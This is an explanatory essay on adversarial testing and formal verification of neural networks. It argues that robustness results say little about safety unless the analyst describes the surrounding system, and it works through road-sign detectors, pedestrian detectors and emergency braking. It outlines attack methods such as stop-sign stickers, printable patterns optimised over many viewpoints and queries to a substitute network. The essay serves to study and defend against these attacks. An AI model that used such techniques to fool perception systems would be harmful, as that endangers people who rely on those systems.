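# What adversarial tests of a neural network show about safety when the surrounding system is unclear

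## What a robustness result says and what a safety claim needs

Adversarial analysis of a neural network searches for inputs that make the network err, or proves that a stated set of inputs contains none. Researchers apply it to networks that read road signs, advise aircraft on turns, screen files for malware and classify text. The result describes only the network, but whether anyone is harmed also depends on the larger system that uses it, which the analyst may only partly know.

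Suppose an analyst finds that a few stickers on a stop sign make an object detector, a network that locates and labels things in images, miss the sign. The analyst doesn't know where the detector will be used. In a car, the miss could cause a collision, unless the car also has a map that marks the junction. In a tool that builds maps from street photographs, the miss leaves one sign off the map, which may matter later to a car that relies on the map. In a photo album, a search for "stop sign" misses one picture. The attack is the same in each case, so the analyst can't tell from it which case applies.

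### The network and the robustness condition

A classifier is the simplest network to reason about. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) defines it as a function f that takes the n pixel values of an image and returns one of k labels. The function is a chain of simpler functions, called layers, and training adjusts their numerical parameters until the chain makes few errors on example images. Nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like, so there is no written specification to check the network against. In a product, the network is one component among others. The system context is everything around the network that determines what its errors lead to: other software, physical machinery, people, the environment and possible attackers.

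An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make the model err. That is the definition Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt, and they note that much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a small change to an input that the network otherwise handles correctly. The narrow usage turns into a precise condition. Let x be an image with true label y, and let D be the perturbation set, meaning the changes to x that the analysis allows. The network is robust at x, with respect to D, if

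f(x + d) = y for every d in D.

A single d in D that produces another label breaks the condition.

Analysts usually describe D by a limit on the size of d. Under the L∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount ε; with ε = 2/255, each colour value can move by at most 2 of its 255 steps. The L0 norm counts how many pixels change, regardless of how much, and the L2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the change. These norms are convenient but match human perception badly. Gilmer and colleagues observe that sliding an image sideways by one pixel, which a person would barely notice, is for most images a large change under any such norm. Stickers change a few pixels a great deal, so a result about small L∞ changes does not cover them.

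The condition also applies to only one image at a time. The textbook chapter *Safety* explains that no useful model is robust everywhere, because some inputs always lie next to the border between two labels. People therefore report "the robustness of the model" as an average over test images, and its meaning depends on which images and which D the analyst chose.

### What each kind of result supports

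A successful attack is the easiest result to interpret. It produces an input x and a perturbation d for which the condition fails, and anyone with access to the network can rerun them. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs for which the attack finds an error within the limit ε. This is a component-level result, meaning it concerns the network's own outputs. It gives a minimum for how many test images are vulnerable, but it doesn't measure how often such inputs occur in use.

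A failed attack supports much less. It shows only that one search, with its particular code and computing budget, found nothing. The search tried some members of D and left the rest, so a robustness score based on it can be far too high. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than their inventors had reported. The result can also depend on the software used. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attack implementations by "optimality", a measure of how closely an attack approaches the best result that any of the tested attacks achieved on the same network. One well-known attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another on the same small-image dataset. If an analyst used the weaker version and found few errors, that result would mostly reflect the library rather than the network.

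A proof covers every member of D, including those no attack has tested. A typical verification tool starts with the range of values D allows for each pixel, then computes bounds on the outputs of each layer, ending with the final scores. If these bounds guarantee that the correct label's score stays above every other label's, the network makes no errors on D. If the bounds are too loose to determine this, the tool splits the problem into cases and computes bounds for each.

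These tools have become quite capable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. One benchmark uses a network with 138 million parameters, though some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change.

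Provable robustness comes with lower accuracy. One classifier from the competition, trained specifically to make its robustness provable, labels 83.54% of test images correctly. At ε = 2/255, the verifier proved robustness for 66.04% of images and ran out of time on another 6.58%, so the true robust share is between 66.04% and 72.62%. A network of the same design, trained for ε = 8/255, was proven robust on only 35.49%.

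A proof has limits of its own, and people forget them more easily because the word is so strong:

- It covers D and nothing else. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls the classes of attack that such proofs address "highly restrictive". The competition's traffic-sign benchmark gives a sense of scale: three networks, three photographs for each and five values of ε, 45 problems in all. Each proof concerns small pixel changes to one photograph of one sign.
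- It may guarantee a wrong answer. On a test image someone knows the true label y. In use nobody does, and the tool can only prove that f(x + d) = f(x), that is, that the label stays the same. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that an image an attacker has already altered can carry a valid certificate too.
- It depends on the tool. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Many tools also reason about exact arithmetic, while the running network rounds its numbers, so a case very close to the border can come out differently in practice.

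### Hazards, safety requirements and attackers

Safety engineering, by contrast, starts with harm. *Safety* defines an accident as an unplanned event that causes harm, and a hazard as a condition of the system in which an accident can happen. Its example of a hazard is a delivery robot driving too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. A network error explains at most the failure to recognise pedestrians. The speed has another cause, and a robot that drives very slowly whenever its view is poor may never enter the hazardous condition.

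Engineers derive safety requirements from hazards. These requirements are statements about the whole system that someone can check. The National Academies describe the usual order: identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe they are, develop safeguards, then specify what the system must do. For an automatic emergency brake, a requirement might be that the car always stays more than two metres from any obstacle ahead. A system-level failure is a breach of such a requirement. Because the requirement doesn't refer to pixels or labels, an attack success rate can't be compared with it directly. Relating the two requires knowledge of the system. According to the National Academies, safety analysis depends on "correct and complete knowledge of all aspects of the system", which is far more than an analyst has with only the detector.

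Safety also differs from security in that it concerns harm from any cause, including weather, wear and bad luck, and not only harm caused by an attacker. Serban and colleagues separate the worry that someone might exploit adversarial examples from the worry that the existence of such examples suggests networks are not robust in the first place. The distinction changes what belongs in D. For a safety claim about road signs, *Safety* suggests random noise, low contrast in poor light, blur from rain on the lens and tilted signs. For a security claim, D should include whatever a real attacker could do, and real attackers prefer simple methods. Gilmer and colleagues point out that anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, with no knowledge of machine learning.

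*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that steal passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. The detector's operators had arranged for human analysts to review uncertain cases, so the system did not rely on the network alone.

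Small perturbations are still worth studying. A search for the worst case can expose an error that random testing would almost never hit, and a proof over D holds whether the change comes from a vandal or from dirt on the lens. But a result for small L∞ changes resolves a typical safety or security question only by luck, unless somebody has checked that D contains the changes that matter.

### Robust networks, safe systems and the other combinations

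All four combinations of network and system occur, and it takes little effort to construct them.

| | Safe system | Unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust network** | The detector withstands every change in D, and the car brakes in good time. | The detector withstands every change in D, but the car brakes too late to stop at the line. |
| **Fragile network** | Stickers fool the detector, which sorts pictures in a photo album. | Stickers fool the detector, which is the car's only source of information about stop signs. |

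Even when the stakes are high, a system with a fragile network can be safe, because other parts can catch the network's errors. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, lists several such checks: comparing the network's output with a map, testing whether successive video frames agree, and switching to a safe mode when confidence is low. Where these checks are missing or too weak, the network's errors can affect the whole system. In one case from *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), an altered stop sign kept the perception system from giving reliable input within the safety margin.

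A robust network in an unsafe system is the combination people find least intuitive. *Safety* uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve makes even a thin-walled tank safe. The chapter adds that accidents often happen while every component works as specified, because the parts interact in a way nobody foresaw or because someone runs the system outside its intended conditions. The second can happen easily. One of the traffic-sign networks in the verification competition labels 96.45% of German test signs correctly but only 81.50% of Chinese ones, on the classes the two countries share. A proof about a German photograph would still hold in a car sold in China, but it would do little to protect the passengers.

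Cullen and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives every image the same label is certified as robust on every input, since no perturbation can change its answer. A stop sign detector that always reports "no sign" would be perfectly stable, but a car that relied on it would miss every stop sign.

So neither property implies the other, but they are related, and how closely depends on the system. If the network is the only safeguard against a hazard, its errors lead almost directly to danger, and robustness against the right D is most of what safety requires. If three independent checks back up the network, making it more robust may have no measurable effect on safety.

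### The 2018 argument and the missing system

*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) is an early statement of this problem and still the clearest. Dreossi and colleagues argued that work on adversarial examples and robust training mostly ignored the semantics and context of the overall system. In their example, the network at the front end of the emergency brake with the two-metre requirement misclassified two pictures. One showed a vehicle too far away to be a danger. The other showed a vehicle slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough to threaten the requirement. An attack success rate counts these errors equally. They wanted requirements on the whole system to steer the search towards errors like the second, and they built a method that does so. Their point was about priorities, and they still thought arbitrary perturbations were worth studying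 from a security standpoint.

The complaint still largely applies. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving systems, finds that most earlier work tests one module in isolation and so misses how an error spreads through the controls to the driving itself. The study may overstate this gap because it aims to fill it, but the practice clearly continues.

The 2018 remedy, however, requires a model of the full system and its environment, and often no such model is available.

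Sometimes nobody has decided yet what system the network will be part of. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier, contributed networks to the verification competition that estimate how much working life a mechanical part has left. The estimate could help a maintenance crew decide when to replace a bearing, or it could inform pilots about the state of their aircraft during flight. A proof that the estimate stays stable when sensor readings drift applies to both uses, but the consequences of an error are very different. The analyst cannot look up the context, but the result can still influence the system's design.

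In other cases the system exists and its owner keeps it closed. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and observe outputs, white-box access also lets the auditor inspect the network's parameters, and "outside-the-box" access covers code, documentation, data and internal test results. White-box access allows the strongest attacks, but a detector's parameters contain no information about the brakes. In principle somebody has the missing facts, but the owner may lack some of them too. When the same researchers surveyed 128 practitioners, the one requirement the practitioners added concerned external components and supply-chain dependencies.

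The hardest case is a component with open-ended uses, such as a general-purpose language model. One customer may use it to answer homework questions, while another may give it access to private data or to tools that act in the world, as Vassilev and colleagues note of generative models. No amount of disclosure would fully describe the systems around such a model, because customers keep using it in new contexts after the analysis is finished.

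## Writing down the assumed system and choosing the analysis

An analyst who can't find out how the surrounding system works can still write a system description, which lists what they know, assume and don't know about that system. They have to write it before choosing an attack or proof, because it determines which changes to the input the analysis should allow and which errors the analyst should look for.

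### The system description

Six entries cover most of what determines where a network's error leads:

- The consumer of the output: which program, machine or person receives it, and whether they receive a label, a score or a list of boxes.
- The physical machinery: what moves, how fast, and how long it takes to stop.
- The operating conditions: where the system runs, in what light and weather, and which inputs it receives how often.
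- Fallbacks and human checks: other sensors, plausibility tests, safe modes, and people with the time and authority to step in.
- Access for tampering: who could change which input, at what point between the scene and the network, and what they would gain.
- The harmful outcome: the event somebody wants to prevent, stated without reference to labels or pixels.

The analyst marks each entry as known, assumed or unknown. "Known" means that a document, a measurement or a responsible person supports the entry. "Assumed" means that the analyst picked a value to proceed, so the result depends on it. "Unknown" means that there is no value yet, and the analyst should work through the plausible ones. If they all lead to the same analysis, the missing value doesn't matter yet. If they don't, the analyst can ask the owner, run an analysis for each value, or limit the conclusion to the values covered.

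The program that uses a network's output is easy to describe too loosely. In *Computer Systems Have 99 Problems, Let's Not Make Machine Learning Another One*, Mohaisen and Chen (2019) discuss an attack that lowers a network's confidence without necessarily changing its label. If the label stays the same and the program reads only the label, the attack has no effect on the program. If the program compares the confidence with a threshold, the attack can change what the program does. Mohaisen and Chen argue that a threat model, which sets out an attacker's aims and abilities, should follow from how the system uses the network.

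The developer may already have the information for some of the entries. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), written for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treats the network as one part of a larger IT system. It describes a planning stage in which developers define the expected inputs, how often each kind occurs and which unusual cases matter, then estimate the accuracy, robustness and speed the task requires. An analyst who asks for the planning documents may be able to replace several assumptions with facts.

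For the entry on tampering, Gilmer and colleagues offer a useful set of categories, ordered here from the most restricted attacker to the least:

- Indistinguishable change: the attacker receives an input and may alter it only in ways no person could detect.
- Content-preserving change: the alteration may be obvious, but the content must survive. People who stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind.
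- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may build any input that looks genuine to a person who is watching.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may build anything that delivers a payload, such as an advertisement in a spam email or a working piece of malware.
- Unconstrained input: anything goes, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face.

Two entries of the description, the human checks and the attacker's purpose, mostly determine the category.

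After reviewing 74 earlier studies, Owotogbe and colleagues proposed similar contents for a robustness audit. They say an audit should define the claim, the system boundary, the disturbances and failure modes, the deployment contexts and the assumptions, and justify whatever it excludes. It should also list unsuitable uses of the model, define where people can review or override decisions, and explain how limited access to outside components restricts the conclusion. Respondents to their survey agreed with the proposed requirements in 81.2% of ratings. However, the respondents were self-selected, as only 143 of 1,720 invited people replied, and nobody has yet tested whether the requirements improve a real audit.

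### Network, attacker and specification

Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct, uses a system S, its environment E, and a specification φ that defines correct behaviour. The question is whether S satisfies φ while operating in E, written S ∥ E ⊨ φ. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) applies this scheme to adversarial analysis, with the network as S, the attacker as E, and robustness as φ.

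An attack begins with an input x and searches for another input x* that meets three constraints:

- Admissibility: x* belongs to the set of inputs that the analysis allows the attacker to produce.
- Distance: x* is close enough to x, usually μ(x, x*) ≤ α, where μ is some measure of difference and α is the limit.
- Target behaviour: the network's response to x* differs from its response to x in the way the attacker wants, by at least an amount β.

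The network fails at x if such an x* exists, and a proof of robustness shows that none does. Admissibility and distance together define the perturbation set D, and the target behaviour defines what counts as an error.

The same network can require very different analyses. Suppose S is a classifier for road signs. If the target behaviour is f(x*) ≠ f(x), any wrong label counts as a successful attack, but if it is f(x*) = "speed limit", only that label does. Dreossi and colleagues note that errors of the first kind are easier to find. If the car stops at every sign it can't identify, many of those errors are harmless, and an attack success rate that includes them overstates the danger.

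Changing E has a similar effect. An attacker who has the network's parameters can calculate which pixel changes increase the error fastest. An attacker who can only send queries to an online service may instead train a substitute network on the answers, attack the substitute, and try the resulting inputs on the original. An analyst who assumes the wrong kind of access will test for impossible attacks or miss feasible ones.

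The formulation changes most when the specification is about the whole system. The attacker then chooses a scene s, such as the positions of cars on a road, and a renderer R turns it into a picture x* = R(s). A simulation M runs the complete system with the network inside it. The target behaviour is a violation of the specification in M, for instance of the requirement from the emergency-brake example that the car stay more than two metres from any obstacle. The distance constraint now compares scenes instead of pixels. The same formulation covers searches for small pixel changes and searches for crashes, but only the search for crashes needs M.

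In this frame, the system description's entry on tampering determines which inputs are admissible, the operating conditions determine which starting inputs x to test, and the harmful outcome determines the target behaviour. The distance limit is harder to justify, because a security analysis needs a reason why the attacker must stay close to x, such as a guard who would notice a larger change. If the description contains no such reason, the limit is there for mathematical convenience.

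The word "environment" can mislead, because E here is only the attacker and doesn't include weather, brakes or drivers. In most of the attacks that Dreossi and colleagues survey, φ concerns only the network's outputs. An analyst can therefore fill in S, E and φ correctly and still leave out most of the system context.

### Matching the technique to the context

Norm-bounded attacks and proofs suit a context in which somebody can alter the digital input, such as a file on its way to a content filter, and has a reason to keep the change small. An attack can find an input that makes the network fail, while a proof gives a guarantee for every input within the limit ε. Ladner and colleagues show what tools can now attempt to certify. The 2026 verification competition included two vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and an object detector. The benchmark designers had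 to shrink both kinds of network. The transformers have two or three layers, label about 60% of small test images correctly, and are tested against changes of at most ε = 1/255. The detector is a version of YOLOv2, a well-known design, with a much smaller core and images of 52 × 52 pixels. Its specification requires that the original object still be detected in at least one box. A proof of this would not show whether the detector also reports objects that aren't there, which matters if its output controls a brake.

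Proofs also take a lot of computing time. Researchers had trained six image classifiers to make proofs easier, but the competition's leading tool still left 2,994 of 60,000 problems unresolved, with up to 1,000 seconds for each problem. For one of the networks, it ran out of time on 14.33% of the images.

A norm-bounded analysis is the wrong choice if someone in the system description could reach the same goal more easily with a change outside D, as the boxing pirates do. It is also wrong if the altered input can't exist. Mohaisen and Chen describe attacks on malware detectors that add noise to a list of features, such as byte counts, which the detector has extracted from a program. A real attacker would have to break into the detector's pipeline to do this. Changing the program until it has those features may stop the program from working.

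If the attacker can reach the scene but not the data, the analysis should look for a physical object, such as a sticker or a printed pattern. The object has to work from many angles and distances, so a search for the best change to a single photograph is not enough. Dreossi and colleagues include a method that optimises over a whole distribution T of transformations, such as rotations and shifts. It looks for the x* that maximises

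E[log P(target label | t(x*))], with t drawn from T,

while the average distance between t(x*) and t(x) stays below a limit. In words, the attack maximises the average log-probability of the label the attacker wants across the views in T. The method delivers a design that someone can print and place in front of a camera. The cost lies in rendering, printing and trials on site, and a failed search guarantees nothing. The analyst has chosen badly if the pattern works on a file but not after printing, or if covering the sign with a bag works just as well.

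Physical attacks of this kind also transfer poorly to other fields. Mohaisen and Chen point out that an attacker can alter a stop sign freely because it has no purpose beyond its appearance. A network packet or a program must still work after the attacker changes it.

Many safety questions involve no attacker. For these, the analysis should search over realistic variations in conditions such as lighting, position and camera angle. DeepXplore, a testing tool that Dreossi and colleagues describe, changes an image's brightness or covers part of it and looks for cases in which several networks trained for the same task disagree. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the tool doesn't need a correct label for each new image. The analyst can also narrow the search to the region of uncertainty, the situations in which the system is safe if the component is always right and unsafe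 if it is always wrong.

Verification tools have begun to handle such variations too. One benchmark in the competition puts a generative network in front of a digit classifier. The generative network uses a few control numbers to slant an image, and the tool tries to prove that the classifier correctly labels every version within a range. Another benchmark covers camera movements inside a room, but its limits, such as 0.00001 metres of travel or 0.00025 degrees of rotation, are smaller than the shaking of any real robot.

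The results of a search over variations depend on how realistic its images are. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) propose two checks on synthetic images. The network's performance on real and synthetic images must differ by less than a threshold, and the activity of its internal units must have a similar distribution on both. The second check is needed because equal scores can depend on which images the testers happened to choose. If most errors appear in images that no camera would record, testers need to improve the renderer before drawing conclusions about the network.

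Probabilistic robustness applies when the variation is random and its distribution Q is known, as it may be for the noise of a particular camera. The robustness condition then becomes

P(f(x + d) ≠ y) ≤ δ, with d drawn from Q,

so the network may err on some members of D as long as they are rare enough. The analysis delivers a probability, which makes it the natural starting point for a failure rate, although that also requires the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. The simplest method is to draw samples and count errors. If n independent samples produce none, the error probability is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of one in a million therefore takes about three million samples without an error.

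This kind of result gives little assurance against an attacker, who doesn't draw from Q. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, cites the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. For a given image it produces a single point. Random sampling would almost never hit that point, yet most undefended networks misclassify it. Gilmer and colleagues also report an artificial dataset on which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the network's ordinary error rate was below one in a hundred million.

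Feedback calls for a different kind of analysis. In a closed loop, the network's output changes the world and therefore its next input, so errors can cancel out or build up. Closed-loop testing runs the network inside a simulation and checks a requirement on the whole system. Reachability analysis computes which states the system can enter. Both methods assess the outcome that matters, but they need a model of the machinery and surroundings. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the designers merged the controller, the equations of motion and a safety condition into a single network, so that ordinary tools can check the condition for every state in a bounded set. Each state consists of only two to six numbers, far fewer than a camera image contains.

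A closed-loop result is misleading when the simulated system meets the requirement only because of something the system description marks as assumed, such as a second sensor. An image-by-image analysis is also misleading if the error rate it measures is only weakly related to how often the closed-loop system fails.

### One pedestrian detector in three systems

Suppose a company sells a detector that draws boxes around people in images, and an analyst has to test it for three customers. The braking system is for a car in which the driver remains responsible. The gate belongs to a warehouse. The descriptions might begin like this:

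| Entry | Emergency braking | Security gate | Photo sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Brake controller (known) | Alarm in a guardroom (known) | Album index (known) |
| Machinery | Car, with a stated stopping distance (assumed) | None that affects the alarm (known) | None (known) |
| Conditions | City roads, day and night, all weather (assumed) | One fixed camera under floodlights (known) | Users' own pictures (assumed) |
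| Fallbacks and checks | Driver (known); radar (unknown) | Guard who watches the video (unknown) | User can browse by hand (known) |
| Tampering | People can alter the scene but not the camera data (assumed) | Intruder chooses clothes and route (known) | Nobody gains from it (assumed) |
| Harm | Car hits a pedestrian, or brakes for nothing and another car hits it | Intruder enters without an alarm | User doesn't find a picture |

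For the brake, the analyst should search over realistic variations and then run the detector in a closed loop. At 50 km/h the car travels about 14 metres per second. With 20 images per second, one missed image uses up 0.7 metres of braking distance, and ten in a row use up 7 metres. The attack success rate per image is the same whether ten misses are scattered or consecutive, but the pedestrian's safety may depend on the difference. The analyst should also run the simulation with and without the radar. If the car stops in time only with the radar, the analyst has to state that condition with the result.

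Attackers might also target the brake, and Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2025), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, show how engineers can rank attacks alongside ordinary failures. They combine two procedures from the car industry. A hazard analysis rates how severe an outcome would be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could still control the car. A threat analysis rates an attack's impact and feasibility. For a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network see an empty road, they rate the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and the overall risk as high.

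The entry on human checks directly affects such ratings. Pavlitska and colleagues give false obstacles a milder rating for controllability because a driver might regain control. They give crafted inputs the worst rating because highly automated cars have no driver to fall back on. The study covers cars that mostly drive themselves, so its ratings don't transfer directly to a brake that assists an attentive driver. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, and another team could reach different ones.

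At the security gate the analyst should look for a physical object, because the intruder wants to go unseen and controls what the camera sees. What D contains depends on whether a guard watches the video, which is unknown. If a guard does, the intruder needs clothes that look normal to a person, which puts the attack in the non-suspicious category. If nobody watches, the intruder could walk in under a cardboard box, and an analyst who studied only subtle patterns on jackets would miss this obvious attack. The fixed camera makes the analysis easier than it would be for a car, since the object has to work from only a small range of angles.

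The photo sorter needs only an ordinary accuracy test on pictures like those its users take. But that conclusion depends on the harm a mistake would cause. If the company later uses the same detector to find and blur people in street photographs before publication, a missed person loses their privacy. There is still no attacker, so the right addition to the accuracy test would be a search over lighting, position and partial occlusion.

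### Arguing that adversarial robustness is irrelevant

A team that concludes a use requires no adversarial testing should be able to defend that decision. Schnitzer and colleagues describe a method for doing so, which breaks a broad concern, such as lack of robustness, into specific goals and attaches to each goal a requirement that reviewers can judge as met or not met. They demonstrate it on the component of a driverless regional train that marks the track in each camera image.

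One of their goals is to argue that robustness against adversarial attacks isn't relevant to the use. To meet it, the team must write the argument down and have it approved by a group with expertise in safety, AI and the field of application. The document is the evidence, and the method requires no experiment. For the train, the argument excludes both altered pixels and misleading objects in the camera's view. The stated reasons are that the risk analysis rated it extremely unlikely that someone would craft adversarial examples to hijack the system, and that even researchers doubt the benefit of this kind of testing and hardening.

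The exclusion applies only to attacks. Schnitzer and colleagues still require tests under sensor noise, difficult light, bad weather, dirt or droplets on the lens, partial occlusion and geometric changes. For each condition, the detector's score on a matching dataset must reach a threshold fixed in advance for that condition. The team must also search for conditions it has not listed.

The principle is sound, but the example supports it only weakly. The paper gives the risk analysis's conclusion without explaining who could reach the track, what they would gain or what easier methods they have. To support its claim that the benefit is doubtful, it cites only a 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, whose improved attacks broke a well-known defence. That result is a reason to distrust defences, but it doesn't show that the weakness is harmless. Pavlitska and colleagues, working on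 cars, rated the risk of a similar attack as high. Both judgements could be right, since trains and cars differ, but a reader can't tell from a one-line estimate of likelihood.

The team could have made a better case from the system description. Someone who wants to harm a train can put an obstacle on the rails, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works whether or not the network is robust. A convincing argument that robustness is irrelevant needs this kind of comparison, with the entries on tampering and harm marked "known" rather than "assumed". It also needs to state what would reopen the question. Owotogbe and colleagues propose that auditors reassess robustness when the data, users, attacks, model or deployment conditions change.

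The approval could also be stricter. For poor design choices, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest sign-off by a set number of independent experts, but for the irrelevance argument they specify neither a number nor independence. They present the train as an illustration and don't claim that its evidence would be sufficient. The method also doesn't estimate how likely the system is to cause harm.

### The dispute over context-free testing

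Many researchers skip this work and test a network against small norm-bounded changes on a standard dataset, then report the score with no particular system in mind. There are good reasons to do this. The test needs only the network and some labelled images, anyone can repeat it, and the scores are comparable if everyone uses the same D. These advantages matter most for a widely reused component, because its publisher can't describe every system that will contain it.

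*RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark for such tests, also defends them on the grounds that networks that resist small changes have proved useful outside security, for instance as a starting point for learning new tasks. It accepts the criticism that robustness involves more than resisting small norm-bounded changes, and calls such resistance "necessary but not sufficient". It is necessary in the sense that a network robust against a large D must also be robust against every smaller set inside it. But a system can be safe with a network that is robust against neither D nor the smaller sets, as the photo sorter is.

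Gilmer and colleagues made the most thorough case against the practice. They found well over fifty papers on defences that used roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it by at most ε. The papers justified these rules on security grounds, but Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case in which an attacker must keep the change undetectable. At a checkpoint with a face scanner and a guard, for example, an attacker would prefer a good mask, which deceives both, to patterned glasses, which deceive only the scanner.

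They also showed that a good score can mean little outside its D. The best defence at the time for a dataset of handwritten digits had withstood many attempts to break it under the standard rules. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background of each image, with no limit on how much, so the digit stayed perfectly readable. The defended network got every image wrong. They then drew a random straight line across each image, using no knowledge of the network, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

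An attacker can also leave images unaltered and wait for an ordinary mistake, which many defences make more common. One classifier from the 2026 competition, trained to be provably robust at ε = 8/255, labels only 57.19% of unaltered test images correctly, so it is a poor choice against someone who can keep submitting images until one gets through.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on part of this, and they printed his view in the same paper. He argued that the ordinary error rate is not the right yardstick for security either, because attackers care about errors that are easy to find and to repeat. Developers should instead approximate the conditions in which the network will run, including how often an attacker is present. The paper includes a comparison that does this. Let p be the share of inputs that come from an attacker. A network with accuracy c on ordinary inputs and r under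 attack has an overall accuracy of

(1 − p)·c + p·r.

A defended network usually has a lower c and a higher r than an undefended one, so there is a value of p above which it is the better choice. For one defence in the comparison, that value was 7.1%. Another defence was not the best choice at any p. The calculation assumes that attackers follow the tested rules and that all errors are equally harmful. Still, it shows that the choice of network can depend on the share of hostile inputs, which is a fact about the surrounding system.

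Later researchers kept the mathematics of perturbation sets but tried to fill the sets with more realistic changes. *RobustBench* also measures accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over types and degrees of corruption. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) learns D from data. It trains a generative network on examples of real-world changes and uses the pictures the network can produce as the perturbation set, which existing defences can then work with. The competition's benchmark with slanted digits follows the same idea. The generator becomes the weak point, because the guarantee doesn't cover real changes that it never learned to produce.

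These methods make D more realistic, but they don't establish which D a given system needs. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues found that practitioners still had no clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes, and warned that the word "guaranteed" leads users to expect more than the schemes deliver. The requirements Owotogbe and colleagues collected include both sides of the dispute, since one is for standard metrics that make results comparable and another is for disturbances and thresholds tailored to the field of use.

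The two requirements are compatible if different parties meet them. The publisher of a reusable detector can run the standard tests and state exactly which D those tests covered. The company that builds the detector into a brake or a gate knows more of the system description, and has to check whether that D contains the changes its system will face.

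## Finding which network errors could cause harm

A search over a network's inputs often finds more errors than anyone can follow up, and many of them may be harmless in the surrounding system. With even a rough model of that system, an analyst can work out where an error could matter before searching for one. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) presents a method for doing this. Falsifying a requirement means finding a run of the system that violates it. The method is compositional because it analyses the network and the rest of the system separately, then combines the results.

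### The method step by step

In the emergency-brake example, a network looks for obstacles in camera images and a controller decides when to brake. Engineers can write the two-metre requirement, Φ, in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on how a system behaves over time:

G[0,T] (‖x_car − x_obstacle‖ ≥ 2)

Here x_car and x_obstacle are positions, and G[0,T] means "at every moment from 0 to T".

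A direct search for violations would have to cover every starting speed, every starting distance and every picture the camera could take. At 1,000 × 600 pixels there are 256^1,800,000 possible pictures. The method therefore leaves the pictures out for as long as it can:

1. Simulate the system as if the network were always right. Call the set of situations in which Φ then holds U⁺. In all other situations the system fails even with a perfect network, so the fault lies elsewhere, for instance in the brakes.
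2. Simulate the system as if the network were always wrong. Call the set of situations in which Φ still holds U⁻. There, the system seems to tolerate the network's errors.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The result, U⁺ \ U⁻, is the region of uncertainty, where safety depends on whether the network is right.
4. Search for network errors, but only in pictures that match situations in this region. Any technique from the previous section can do the searching.
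5. Run the complete system with each error. If it violates Φ, the analyst has found a system-level failure. If it doesn't, update the region and go back to step 4.

The loop ends when the analyst finds a failure or runs out of time. It saves work because a situation in steps 1 and 2 is just two numbers, a speed and a distance, and step 4 runs only the network. Only step 5 needs the real network and the rest of the system together, and by then few candidates are left. The analyst can also skip step 2 and search all of U⁺, but then has to follow up more harmless errors.

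### The emergency-braking study

Dreossi and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car that approaches a stationary one at up to 40 mph, from up to 60 m away. They required that the cars never collide. A radar measured distances up to 30 m. Beyond that, the controller relied on an image classifier to detect obstacles, so the region of uncertainty contained only starting conditions in which the cars were at least 30 m apart.

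To search the region, they described each picture of a desert road by three numbers for the other car's distance, its sideways position and the picture's brightness. They tested AlexNet, an image classifier, on 1,000 evenly spread combinations and interpolated between the results. AlexNet tended to recognise a car in either lane but to miss one in the middle of the road.

Whether a missed obstacle led to a crash depended on small differences in the car's starting speed and distance. At 25 mph, the car crashed when it started 40 m from the obstacle but stopped in time when it started 45 m away. At 27 mph, it crashed from 45 m too. The researchers then repeated the 27 mph run with the obstacle moved sideways to where they expected AlexNet to recognise it, and the car stopped. This is good evidence that the miss caused the crash.

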